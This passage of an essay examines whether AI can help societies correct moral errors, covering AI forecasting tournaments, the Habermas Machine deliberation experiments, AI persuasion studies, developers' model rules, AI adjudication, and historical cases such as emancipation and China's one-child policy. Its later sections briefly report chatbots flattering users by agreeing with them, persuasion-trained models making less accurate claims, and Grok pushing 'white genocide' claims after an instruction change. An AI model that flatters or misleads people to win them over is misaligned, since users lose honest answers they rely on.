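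On 5 September an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. The winning system's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters in the world, and *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. But the cup's results are consistent with the ForecastBench result.

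Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* mentions that the forecasting company Mantic has worked for the British government.

A legislator considering a reform needs a conditional forecast, which predicts what will happen if the reform passes. Most forecasting tournament questions are unconditional. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts there expect gradual improvement but think AI still trails the best human forecasters.

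Even a good conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose a forecaster predicts that fewer people will go to church in a country that legalises same-sex marriage. The prediction may be right only because countries tend to pass such laws when religion is already declining, in which case the law caused none of the fall. To isolate the law's effect, a forecaster has to compare cases that are alike in everything except the law. AI could work through far more combinations of circumstances than a person, and at least one company sells something like this, but nobody has shown how well it works. The institute's researchers are testing the idea in a computer strategy game, because they can go back to a saved position, change one thing and play on.

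AI can already predict the results of some experiments on people. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues gave GPT-4 descriptions of 70 American survey experiments and asked how participants had responded. Its predictions of the effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and correlated equally well for studies that were unpublished when its training ended. It tended to exaggerate the size of the effects. In 2025 another team described Centaur, a model trained on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments, which predicted the choices of new participants better than most specialised theories.

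A campaigner could use this to test a hundred versions of a message before printing one. But survey experiments measure how someone answers alone, a few minutes after reading a paragraph. A norm holds because people expect others to follow it and to disapprove of anyone who doesn't, and those expectations take years to change.

### From four months to forty years

The Metaculus Cup tests forecasts about four months ahead. Some of that skill probably carries over to forecasts forty years ahead, since the same habits may matter, such as starting from how often similar things have happened and adjusting for the details. Tetlock and colleagues found that averaging many people's forecasts helped most at 25 years, where differences between forecasters were largely random noise. An AI system can easily produce and average many forecasts.

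Forecasting errors too small to notice over four months add up over decades. Suppose a forecaster estimates that a practice has a 1% chance each year of provoking a violent backlash, which makes 22% over 25 years. If the true chance is 2% a year, the 25-year chance is 40%. Over four months, the two chances are about 0.3% and 0.7%. In 300 such four-month questions, a forecaster using the 1% rate would expect one backlash and a forecaster using the 2% rate would expect two, so a tournament would barely tell them apart.

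Feedback on long-run forecasts is also scarce. Developers can test an AI system on past events by giving it only the information available beforehand, then correct their method and try again. They can do this thousands of times for questions that take months to resolve, but hardly at all for questions that take decades. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes an AI system that took five minutes to estimate a 7% chance that colds and similar infections in the United States will halve by 2040. It gave sensible reasons, including that more than 200 viruses cause colds, but nobody can check the estimate for fourteen years, and a single result will be weak evidence of whether 7% was right.

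Researchers could test long-run predictions without waiting for the outcomes by using models trained only on text from before a certain date. They could ask Talkie, the pre-1930 model, what would follow if a state legalised divorce or banned corporal punishment, and score its answers straight away against what happened. Some forecasters already want this kind of test. But even with better models, a hundred questions about the twentieth century would not be a hundred independent tests, because the same depression and world war affected the outcomes.

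Forecasters have lately done worst on AI. Year after year, leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that, before the end of the year, AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of unsolved questions in mathematics. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists that forecast among their misses. Some experts say that all these errors may be one error, because different AI skills improve together. Popper would have expected AI to be hard to forecast, since new discoveries matter most there.

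According to Hindustan Times, Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an edge over AI when forecasting years ahead, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test that rigorously.

### What people expected free labour to do

Emancipation is a rare case in which people made public forecasts about a changed norm and could later compare them with the results. Planters said freed people would not work and the colonies would be ruined. According to the Prindle Institute podcast, Condorcet also expected immediate freedom to make the economy collapse and cost slaveholders their fortunes, which helps to explain why he wanted emancipation to be gradual. Many abolitionists predicted instead that the plantations would carry on and pay wages, because they took from Adam Smith the idea that free workers cost less than slaves in the end. Edward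 Stanley, the minister who brought the emancipation bill to Parliament in 1833, called it a "mighty experiment".

Enslaved people in Haiti revolted in 1791, and France recognised their freedom in 1794. General Toussaint Louverture needed exports to pay for his army, so he made them stay on the plantations under military discipline, though most wanted land of their own. By the 1820s Haiti exported only a tiny fraction of the sugar it had sold in 1789, but nearly half as much coffee, which a family can grow on a small plot. Years of war had also killed a large part of the population and wrecked the mills, so we can't tell from these figures what freedom alone would have done.

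In Jamaica, the law made freed people work without pay as "apprentices" for most of the week until 1838. Planters then charged rent for the cottages and gardens where the workers had always lived, and many families left for the hills and bought small farms. Sugar output by the early 1840s was about half what it had been in the decade before emancipation. In Barbados and Antigua, where there was little spare land, output rose slightly. Under the same law, the planters' forecast of falling output therefore looked right in Jamaica and wrong in Barbados and Antigua. The difference seems to have depended largely on whether freed people had anywhere else to go, which few public forecasts had treated as the main factor.

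In the United States, President Andrew Johnson returned to its former owners most of the land that the army had set aside for freed families. Those families refused to work in gangs, and landowners would not sell them land. The two sides settled on sharecropping, in which a family farmed a plot and handed over part of the crop. The economists Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch estimated that freed people worked roughly a third fewer hours per person than they had under slavery. Even so, by about 1880 the South was growing as much cotton as before the war, though white farmers grew a larger share of it than they had before.

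Anderson calls these regimes experiments in living and asks what people thought they were testing. Planters and many abolitionists judged the results by the quantity of sugar or cotton produced. Freed people wanted to know whether they could control their own hours, work their own land and keep their families together. Anderson argues that by contesting the terms, freed people in all three countries won more freedom than the moral arguments of many white abolitionists would have given them.

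A computer that accurately predicted in 1833 that Jamaica's sugar output would fall by 50% would have strengthened the planters' case, but the forecast would have missed that much of the fall came from freed people making their own choices about work. Some evidence of what they would choose already existed. Enslaved Jamaicans grew food on their own plots and sold it at market, and Haitians had shown for a generation what they preferred. A system that gave this evidence proper weight might have led to better questions than the ones Parliament asked.

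Anderson's cases were poor experiments by scientific standards. Wars, prices and tariffs changed at the same time as the labour laws. Freed people had not agreed to the terms, and they suffered from the failures. In the American South, white politicians later took back much of what freed people had won, so their participation didn't guarantee a lasting result. Historians still disagree about how to interpret the outcome. In History in Focus, Pieter Emmer objects to the usual picture of freed people as underdogs whose mistakes could always be excused.

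### The projections behind China's one-child policy

Population is one of the easier things to forecast a few decades ahead, because most of the people who will be alive in twenty years have already been born. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* includes a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. The actual population that year was about 6.1 billion.

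In the same year, China's leaders used population projections to justify the one-child policy, one of the most drastic reforms of family life any government has tried. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traced its origins in *Just One Child* (2008). Universities had barely begun to rebuild the social sciences after the Cultural Revolution, so China had few demographers, but its missile scientists had computers and prestige. One of them, Song Jian, found European work that applied control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, to population. This work drew on the Club of Rome, whose 1972 report had used a computer model to warn that growth would outrun the world's resources.

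Song and his colleagues planned China's population much as engineers plan a missile's path. They chose a target of around 700 million people in a century's time and worked out which birth rate would reach it. They calculated that China would have more than four billion people by 2080 if women went on having three children each. If women had one child each, the population would peak at just over a billion and fall to about 370 million. Greenhalgh argues that these projections made a one-child limit look like the only scientific choice, although other specialists wanted to let couples have two children several years apart.

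The population projections behind China's one-child policy were calculated correctly, but the alarming one assumed that women would have three children each for a century, when the average had already fallen from nearly six to under three during the 1970s. The model also left out how families would respond to the policy, even though most rural parents relied on a son to support them in old age.

In September 1980 the Chinese Communist Party published an open letter asking its members to have only one child. It reassured those who feared a shortage of girls by pointing to surveys of first births, and said that an ageing population was at least forty years away. In 1983 alone officials carried out some 20 million sterilisations, many of them forced. Rural resistance led the government to let many couples try again if their first child was a girl. As ultrasound scanners spread through the country,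 many couples used them to identify and abort girls, and by 2004 about 121 boys were born for every 100 girls, compared with a natural figure of about 105. The prediction about ageing was fairly accurate, but it did not help the people who are old now. From 2016 couples throughout the country could have two children, but the birth rate stayed low, and the population began to shrink in 2022.

The limit doesn't explain all of this. South Korea also had a large surplus of boys in the 1990s without any such rule, and birth rates fell across East Asia. Many demographers dispute Chinese officials' claim that the policy prevented 400 million births, because the birth rate was already dropping. Even now, judging the policy requires estimating what would have happened without it.

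A modern AI system would probably have done better than Song's model. It could have found the evidence that parents wanted sons and that birth rates were already falling, and produced a range of outcomes instead of Song's confident curves. It might also have made a drastic policy look more scientific than it was. The leaders' worst mistake was relying on one model and excluding the people who disagreed with it, which a better model would not have corrected.

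### What to forecast and what to try

| Question about a changed norm | What AI can add | What only a trial can show |
|---|---|---|
| How will births, prices or school attendance move over the next year or two? | Forecasts that people can soon check | Whether the change itself caused the movement |
| How will people first respond to a rule or a message? | Predictions of answers to surveys | Whether the response lasts |
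| How will people adapt over decades? | A wider range of possibilities, and a list of ways the reform could go wrong | Which of them happens, at least in one place |
| Will those who live under the norm come to accept it? | Evidence of what they want now | What they think after living with it |

AI is most useful where many similar cases already exist. If forty countries have raised the school-leaving age, it can gather the results and estimate the effect in a forty-first. For a norm that no society has tried, it can still rule out some bad arguments, such as those that assume women will have three children each until 2080. It can also help design a trial by predicting which places are alike enough to compare.

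Trials have limits too. A county can't test a norm that works only if the whole country follows it, and nobody can wait sixty years for a result before deciding. People in a trial may behave differently because they know it could end, which also matters when governments choose between permanent and temporary laws. The results of a trial in one place may not hold elsewhere or under later conditions.

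In 1985 Liang Zhongtang, a teacher at a Party school who had argued against China's one-child limit, won permission to test a different rule in Yicheng, a rural county in Shanxi province. Couples there could have two children if they married late and waited several years between births. Between the censuses of 1982 and 2000, the county's population grew by about 21%, compared with about 25% for the country as a whole, and its balance of boys and girls stayed closer to normal. Results from one county of some 300,000 people can't prove what would have happened everywhere, but they were a good reason to try the rule more widely. The national limit stayed in place for another fifteen years after the 2000 census.

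## Would AI give dissenters a better hearing?

Liang Zhongtang got his policy trial in Yicheng because officials listened to him even though he disagreed with them. Few dissenters get that far. To get a proper hearing, they must be able to state their case, reach people who can act on it, and get an answer from them. Bentham never made his case in public, and nobody answered the Germantown Quakers. Mendonça got an answer largely in his favour, but the slave trade continued, so even a full hearing doesn't guarantee change.

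People who object to a change that most others have accepted are dissenters too. The view that only a man and a woman can marry was ordinary in the Netherlands in 1980 and is unusual there now. If a reform turns out to be a mistake, the people who still object to it may be the first to notice. An AI system that passed on only reformers' complaints would remove a check that traditionalists want to keep.

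### Help with stating a case

A farm worker who left school at twelve can now describe his complaint aloud in his own language and get back a clear letter in the language of the court. That is a gain, but it matters who appears to be speaking. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested two ways of helping junior members of a group who disagreed with their seniors. In one, the AI posted its own counterarguments. In the other, it also paraphrased and posted private messages from the juniors, so that nobody could tell whose points they were.

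When the AI offered its own counterarguments, the juniors were more satisfied and felt less marginalised, and they felt no less safe about speaking. When the AI also spoke for them, they wrote more but felt less safe and less influential. Seniors often discounted AI-written messages, and juniors no longer felt the points were theirs. Anonymity protects dissenters, but it also removes what makes testimony persuasive. Justice Powell knew and trusted his clerk, so the clerk could have told him something that an anonymous paraphrase could not.

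### How the Habermas Machine works

Consulting everyone takes time. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes how Americans revised the rules on who gets a donated kidney. The process gave a serious hearing to patients and doctors who thought the old rules were unfair, but it took 20 years.

Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system to make such consultation faster. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe the procedure:

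1. About five people each spend five minutes privately writing what they think about a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 possible statements for the group.
3. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the 16 statements.
4. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes and keeps the winning statement. It does this several times to produce four winners.
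5. The participants rank those four themselves, and the top statement goes back to the group.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of it. The system uses the critiques to write revised statements, the group votes again, and each person chooses between the first winner and the revised one.

A round takes about 15 minutes, and the participants never talk to one another.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. In each of 75 groups of six, one member acted as a rival mediator and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals. Outside judges saw no significant difference in how well the two sets of statements included the minority's view.

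Group members' views also moved closer together. The gap between the share who agreed and the share who disagreed with a position widened by about eight percentage points, and in one set of groups the share that reached unanimity rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. The gap didn't change when 372 other people only read each other's opinions.

### How the minority fared

To measure the minority's influence, Tessler and colleagues used software to place each opinion and statement on a scale from "agree" to "disagree". The minority averaged 29% of a group. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the critiques gave dissenters more than proportional influence on the final text.

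Although dissenters influenced the wording, people's own views tended to move toward the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. This may be because the majority had better reasons or because agreement is attractive, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

In a further test, 200 people chosen to represent the British population met online for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine questions. Opinion across the groups moved in a consistent direction on five of the questions.

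| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

Two of these views, support for more generous asylum rules and national pride, went from minority to majority. They usually appeal to different people, so the procedure didn't obviously favour reformers over traditionalists. But nobody changed their view on Brexit, the evidence for the last three shifts is weak, and the whole analysis was exploratory.

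A 29% minority is also much larger than the groups that first objected to slavery. Someone who wants to lower the voting age has millions of allies, whereas Benjamin Lay's own church disowned his antislavery book. The researchers also chose questions unlikely to provoke offensive comments, so their results provide little evidence about views that nearly everyone finds absurd or shocking. Many moral errors first came to light through such views. Since this was a research exercise, no minister had to respond to what the groups wrote.

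### Is agreement the right goal?

Habermas himself objected to Google's "Habermas Machine". *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025) reports that he told a German newspaper the researchers had misunderstood his theory and were apparently using his name for promotion. The philosopher Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, questions the kind of agreement such a machine produces. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas never thought discussion should be steered towards consensus, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's freedom to work out their views together. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, adds that the tool gives humans a secondary role.

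Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* argues for leaving some disagreements open. In democracies, opposition rights, minority protections and judicial review let the losing side challenge today's decision tomorrow. An AI system has to optimise for something, and if that is consensus, the losing side's case may drop out of the record. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can report a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a settled disagreement. That answers the objection when the statement sets out the dissent, but a reader who sees only "most of us agree, with some reservations" can't learn what the reservations were.

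The voting rule is a more specific problem. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that the machine uses the Schulze method, a form of ranked voting that lets even a slight majority override a minority. Suppose the language model writes 99 neutral summaries and one that insults a minority. If voters regard the neutral summaries as interchangeable, the method treats them as one option, and a slight majority that prefers the insulting summary can make it win. The favourable figures for minorities are averages, so they don't rule out such a case.

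Chooi and colleagues propose a guarantee instead. A coalition of 30% of the voters could block a statement if its members all preferred the same 70% of the possible statements to it. A larger coalition would need to agree on fewer alternatives, and a smaller one on more. This would protect substantial minorities well, but a lone dissenter among a hundred voters could block only a statement that she ranked in about the worst hundredth, and the rule wouldn't get her argument into the text. It was also tested only on preferences that ChatGPT generated for imaginary people.

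Large groups make it harder for small minorities to be heard. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements. If 50 of the 1,000 share an unusual view and everyone is seated at random, about 60 tables will have nobody who holds it, 32 will have one person, and nine will have two or more. The view could disappear in the first round. Organisers could instead seat some of the 50 together first, so they can develop their case before meeting the majority.

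People also have limited time to read and write, so *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. That would let more people take part, but an official who reads the debate would not have met anyone who holds the views in it. A representative built from someone's past opinions may also keep its position when that person would change theirs.

### Opinions that models leave out

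General-purpose models have no built-in election to protect minority views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI had changed their lives, and asked language models to summarise them. Participants also said whether they thought their view was a minority one. Every model represented the opinions of people who thought they were in the minority less well than it represented other opinions.

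The problem is worse if officials ask a model what the public thinks instead of asking the public. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) cites research by James Bisbee and colleagues, who found that opinions simulated by a language model were more biased than real survey data and underrepresented minority views in particular. A model that predicts the most likely answer for a person of a given age, sex and party will tend to miss people who disagree with their own group. Reform often starts with such people, as it did with the minority of Quakers who first opposed slaveholding.

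Tessler and colleagues warn of a related bias in the Habermas Machine. If the model that predicts votes is less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain themselves, the election will favour people who express themselves well. They suggest showing participants the predictions about them so they can correct mistakes. This would be a sensible requirement for any system that represents people's views.

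### A loop between models and their users

Models learn beliefs from what people write, people pick up beliefs from models, and later models learn from what those people write. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Tianyi Qiu and three colleagues argue that this loop can entrench beliefs, including false ones.

Suppose 60 people in 100 think a norm is sound, and everyone reads in an AI model's output that most people agree. Ten doubters trust the model and change their minds. The next model is trained on data from a population split 70 to 30, so its output presents the majority view with more confidence. That added confidence reflects no new evidence about the norm, because the original 60 opinions have in effect been counted twice.

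Qiu and his colleagues found that simulated groups of AI agents could lock in beliefs this way. In records of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models, they also found sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of what users wrote about after new versions came out. These drops fit the hypothesis but don't establish it, because a new version may attract different users or be used for different tasks, and people who write about fewer things haven't necessarily changed their beliefs.

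Tiribelli worries about an older kind of AI, the algorithms that choose what people see online. Buchanan and Powell hold that large-scale moral progress needs wide exposure to other ways of living, dispersed control over communication, and a habit of giving reasons that don't simply appeal to authority. Tiribelli argues that algorithms built to maximise clicks undermine these conditions by sorting people into groups that already agree. As the groups become more entrenched, their members get less practice defending or revising their moral views, and a society can lose moral gains.

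The best direct evidence doesn't fully support her. In an experiment published in 2023, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues changed the Facebook feeds of about 23,000 Americans for three months around the 2020 election, cutting content from like-minded sources by roughly a third. They found no measurable effect on political attitudes. Three months may be too short to undo habits that took years to form, and the study didn't test moral reasoning. But the experiment makes it harder to assume that feeds cause the damage.

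Like-minded company also helps dissenters. The Quakers could organise against slavery partly because they had a community of their own, and gay people found support among one another before many of them came out. It matters most whether such groups eventually have to argue with outsiders. Tiribelli accepts that redesigned algorithms could encourage this. A feed that occasionally showed people the best case against their views would be a modest start.

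Chatbots can also fail dissenters by agreeing with them, since praising an objection does not answer it. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) notes that fair discussion requires people to give reasons, but that users often prefer to hear that they are right.

AI can also answer people well. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which replied to the particular evidence each person gave. Their belief fell by about a fifth and stayed lower for at least two months. Few officials would have the patience to answer people this way. But only the believers could learn from these conversations. If one of them had been right, the people in a position to act would not have found out.

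### Persuasion for whoever can reach people

If decision-makers won't listen, dissenters can try to persuade the public. In June 2026, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

AI could help small movements a great deal by giving any group a skilled advocate at low cost. The British abolitionists had Clarkson and Wilberforce, but most causes never find advocates that good. Dissenters also have more people left to win over. If 2% of a country agrees with a campaign, nearly everyone it talks to is a possible convert, while its opponents will spend much of their effort on people who already agree with them.

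The dissenters' opponents can buy the same AI advocate, however, and use it to talk to more people. Suppose each conversation has a 5% chance of changing someone's mind. A movement that can pay to reach 10,000 people would win about 500 of them, while an industry that can reach a million would win about 50,000. When good advocates were scarce, a gifted speaker could partly make up for a lack of money. The planters and merchants who defended the British slave trade could pay for pamphlets, but they had to find someone who could write them well. If everyone has a good advocate, advertising budgets and control of popular apps matter more.

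Persuasive power doesn't favour the truth either. An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, with about 77,000 participants, found that training models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and that the methods that increased persuasiveness also made the models' claims less accurate. A tool that gathers facts quickly helps a dissenter with good evidence, but an opponent willing to invent facts may gain more from it. Public records of who paid for an AI campaign and what it told people would at least let critics check its claims.

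### Who decides what a model will say

Developers publish rules for how their models should treat disputed subjects. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec says the assistant should present the strongest arguments for each significant view and give views attention in proportion to their support and the quality of the evidence. It makes an exception for fundamental violations of human rights such as slavery, which the assistant should plainly call wrong. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to be even-handed on contested questions and able to make the best case for positions they don't hold.

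These rules are reasonable, and a traditionalist and a reformer could both accept them. But if attention is proportional to support, someone who is nearly alone gets little of it. In 1750, a model following this rule would have reported slavery as a widely supported practice with a few Quaker critics. Most readers today agree with the exception for slavery because the dispute is over. The second half of the rule, about the quality of the evidence, would have helped the critics, provided that the model could judge the evidence differently from most people.

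Owners can also change the rules quickly. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's standing instructions. Few newspapers could have changed what they told so many readers so easily, and users might not have noticed a subtler change.

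Governments have also begun to make demands. China's 2023 rules require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order gives "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an example of the dogma it is meant to keep out.

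Defenders say that a government may choose what it buys, like any customer, and that the order does not restrict private sales. They also point to real failures. In 2024 Google's Gemini produced images of racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers, and several studies had found that popular chatbots leaned left on political questionnaires. Chooi and colleagues cite research suggesting that models are more politically moderate before their final training than after it. This evidence gave conservatives reason to think that developers were giving them a worse hearing. The order also lets companies comply partly by disclosing their instructions and tests, which would help all users spot a slant.

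Critics reply that an order that names one side's ideas as dogma isn't neutral. "Ideological" is also vague enough that officials could use it against any answer they dislike. Companies tend to sell versions of the same model to everyone, so a condition in a government contract could affect the answers the public gets. A later president could use the same power to list opposition to same-sex marriage as a dogma. Traditionalists and reformers could each find themselves out of power, so both have a reason to prefer disclosure rules to rules about content.

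### Judges who never meet the people they judge

Courts are among the few institutions that have to answer a complaint from someone with no influence. Using AI to decide cases might make those answers faster and more consistent. But van Grunsven (2026) argues in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress* that it would also make it harder for courts to notice new wrongs.

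She starts from the philosopher Iris Murdoch's idea that people have to learn to see others properly. Most people recognise a stranger on a train as a person with a life of his own, yet non-autistic people have often misread autistic people's gestures as meaningless. Judges can make the same mistake, but a judge who faces a defendant in court may realise that a general rule treats people like him badly. An AI system works with what others have recorded about the defendant, and those records may leave out the detail that would have changed the judge's mind.

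AI trained on past rulings also tends to repeat them. Human judges follow precedent too, but they sometimes find reasons to depart from it, their values change with age, and younger judges eventually replace them. Van Grunsven fears that people who expect no change will stop asking for it. In 1990 disabled protesters left their wheelchairs and crawled up the steps of the US Capitol to demand a law against discrimination, and the members of Congress they were appealing to could be moved by the sight.

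She concedes a good deal to the other side. In the ten years after that law took effect, employers won 92% of the court cases brought under it, so meeting disabled people in court did not reliably make judges see their point. Her argument also fits trial courts better than appeal courts, which make many of the changes to legal rules but usually hear from lawyers, with the parties absent or silent. And many people never get in front of a judge because courts are slow and lawyers are expensive, so their alternative to an automated decision may be no decision at all.

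No country has handed its courts over to AI, and van Grunsven expects the trouble to come from partial use. The European Union's AI Act classes systems that help judges interpret facts and law as high-risk and requires a human to make the final decision. But people tend to defer to a machine's recommendation, so a busy judge may approve whatever the system recommends. Van Grunsven suggests that AI could instead review judges' decisions and flag patterns of bias for discussion. This would leave courtroom encounters in place and might catch what people missed in them.

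Whether to automate could also depend on what the complaint is about. A tenant who says her landlord wrongly kept her deposit mostly needs a quick, accurate ruling, but one who says the deposit law itself is unjust needs to reach someone with the authority to change it or to explain why it should stand. A court could let AI draft rulings on whether a rule was broken and send every challenge to a rule to a human judge, along with a list of earlier complaints that made the same point.

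## What speaks for slow moral correction, and what do reformers answer?

A judge who hears a complaint against a long-standing rule must decide how much the rule's age counts in its favour. Conservative writers have given at least five reasons why it should count. Each reason depends on a different condition, so an objection that defeats one may not defeat another. Slavery is a hard test for all of them, because it was very old and very wrong.

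### Five reasons to leave an old norm alone

In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), Burke argued that each person's "private stock of reason" is small, and that people do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations, and of ages". On this view, an old custom holds the results of many trials that nobody alive could repeat. That is true only if the people who lived under the custom could add what they learned. Enslaved people knew more about slavery than anyone, but they had no say in the rules. Burke also wrote that thinkers who look for the hidden wisdom in an old prejudice "seldom fail" to find it. He meant this as praise, but a search that nearly always succeeds can't tell a sound custom from a bad one. In the 1830s, for example, Thomas Dew and William Harper looked for the wisdom in slavery and claimed to find a great deal.

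Friedrich Hayek explained how a custom could be useful without anyone knowing why. Groups that happened to adopt helpful rules prospered, and other groups copied them or disappeared. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) he added that moral rules improve when people follow them voluntarily, because a few can then break a rule despite their neighbours' disapproval and show whether something else works better. Slaves couldn't experiment in this way, because the law and whippings stopped them.

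Hayek's process also favours whatever helps a group to last, even if some people suffer for it. *The Rents From Trade and Coercive Institutions* (2024) shows that coercive rules can also last because powerful people are able to defend them, which is the interest explanation again. It studies 14 British sugar colonies in the West Indies between 1838 and 1913, a period during which sugar prices collapsed. Planters there had supported rules that kept wages low, for example by keeping land out of peasants' hands. In colonies where the land was poorly suited to sugar, planters lost power, the rules became less harsh, wages rose by 20% and the imprisonment rate halved. Where the land was well suited to sugar, planters kept their power and wages fell by 24%.

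G. K. Chesterton makes the most modest argument for slow correction in *The Thing* (1929). He says a reformer who finds a fence across a road and sees no use for it should find out why somebody put it there before deciding whether to remove it. The argument applies only to people who don't know a norm's purpose, so it would not have applied to the Parliament of 1788, where everyone knew what slavery was for.

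In *On Being Conservative*, the English political philosopher Michael Oakeshott argued that any change brings a certain loss and only a possible gain. He therefore put the burden of proof on the innovator and preferred small changes that answer a particular defect. But he also said that this attitude suits people who have something to enjoy and will be weak where the present offers little. An enslaved woman had very little to lose by emancipation, and her gain was not in much doubt. The certain loss fell on her owner. Oakeshott's reasoning works when the same people stand to lose and to gain.

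The Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen was a socialist, but in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011) he defended a bias in favour of valuable things that already exist. He argued that someone who loves an old college or a particular person should not replace either with a slightly better one, because each matters for itself and not just for the amount of value it contains. Cohen did not extend this bias to injustice, so his argument does not defend slavery. It could at most protect valuable things connected with slavery, such as a fine plantation house, which could be preserved without keeping anyone enslaved.

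### Burke's plan for ending slavery

Burke did not think slavery's age justified it. He drafted the *Sketch of the Negro Code* in 1780, seven years before the British campaign began, to regulate the slave trade and West Indian slavery until both ended. *Edmund Burke* records that he spoke for total abolition of the trade in 1789 and supported it again in 1791. In April 1792, a week after the Commons voted for gradual abolition, he sent his draft to Henry Dundas, the home secretary, who had led the gradualists.

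The draft's preamble says that slavery should end as soon as possible without "great inconveniences in the sudden change of practices of such long standing". The draft limits the number of captives a ship may carry for its size and offers captains a bounty if no more than one captive in thirty dies. On the islands, a Protector would hear slaves' complaints, prosecute cruel owners and send inspectors to every plantation. Owners could not sell husbands away from wives, or children under sixteen away from their parents. Nobody could inflict more than thirteen lashes for one offence without a magistrate's order.

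The draft let a man buy his freedom, at a price set by two magistrates, if he was at least thirty, had three children born in lawful marriage and held a certificate of good behaviour from a minister. He could buy his wife and children at half their market price. Since most West Indian slave populations were not replacing themselves, few men would have had three surviving children, let alone the money. Free people could be sold back into slavery if the Protector and two magistrates judged them "incorrigibly idle, dissolute and vicious". The draft sets no date for ending slavery.

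In his letter to Dundas, Burke gave two practical reasons for going slowly. He thought planters would find slaves somehow as long as slavery continued, and that banning the trade would make it illegal and therefore leave it unreformed. He also doubted the abolitionists' theory that planters would treat their slaves better once they could no longer buy new ones. Later events supported him on both the illegal trade and the treatment of slaves. Illegal traders supplied Brazil for two decades after it banned the trade in 1831. History in Focus reports that West Indian planters did spend more on food, housing and medical care as slave prices rose. But according to Griffith Hughes's (2003) dissertation on the end of slavery in Jamaica, the slave populations still failed to grow except in Barbados.

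Burke foresaw the problem of enforcement better than he solved it. He dismissed the reforms passed by the planters' assemblies as "arrant trifling" because nobody would enforce them, and he relied on the Protector to enforce reform. Britain later appointed such officials in the colonies it ruled directly, but an official couldn't easily protect slaves from the planters who held power where he lived. In 1832 Captain Charles Elliot, the Protector of Slaves in Guyana, wrote to the Colonial Office, "As to my office it is a delusion." He reported that the planters obstructed the courts, and he expected the slaves to take matters into their own hands.

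Nobody tried Burke's full plan. Smith notes in *Edmund Burke’s Negro Code* that no one introduced it in Parliament and that it appeared in print only fifteen years after his death. Dundas's part in the delay is still disputed. Mullen (2021), in *Henry Dundas*, calls him a "Great Delayer", while his defenders say that an immediate ban would have failed. Some of his admirers later claimed that slavery itself would nearly have died out by the 1820s if the abolitionists had accepted his terms. But the House of Lords shelved the gradual measure too, so it is unclear what more the abolitionists could have gained by accepting Dundas's terms.

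### Reformers on being told to wait

British abolitionists were themselves gradualists about slavery. In *A Letter on the Abolition of the Slave Trade* (1807), William Wilberforce argued for ending the trade at once but defended the abolitionists for not freeing the slaves. Elizabeth Heyrick, a Quaker from Leicester, attacked this position in her pamphlet *Immediate, Not Gradual Abolition* (1824).

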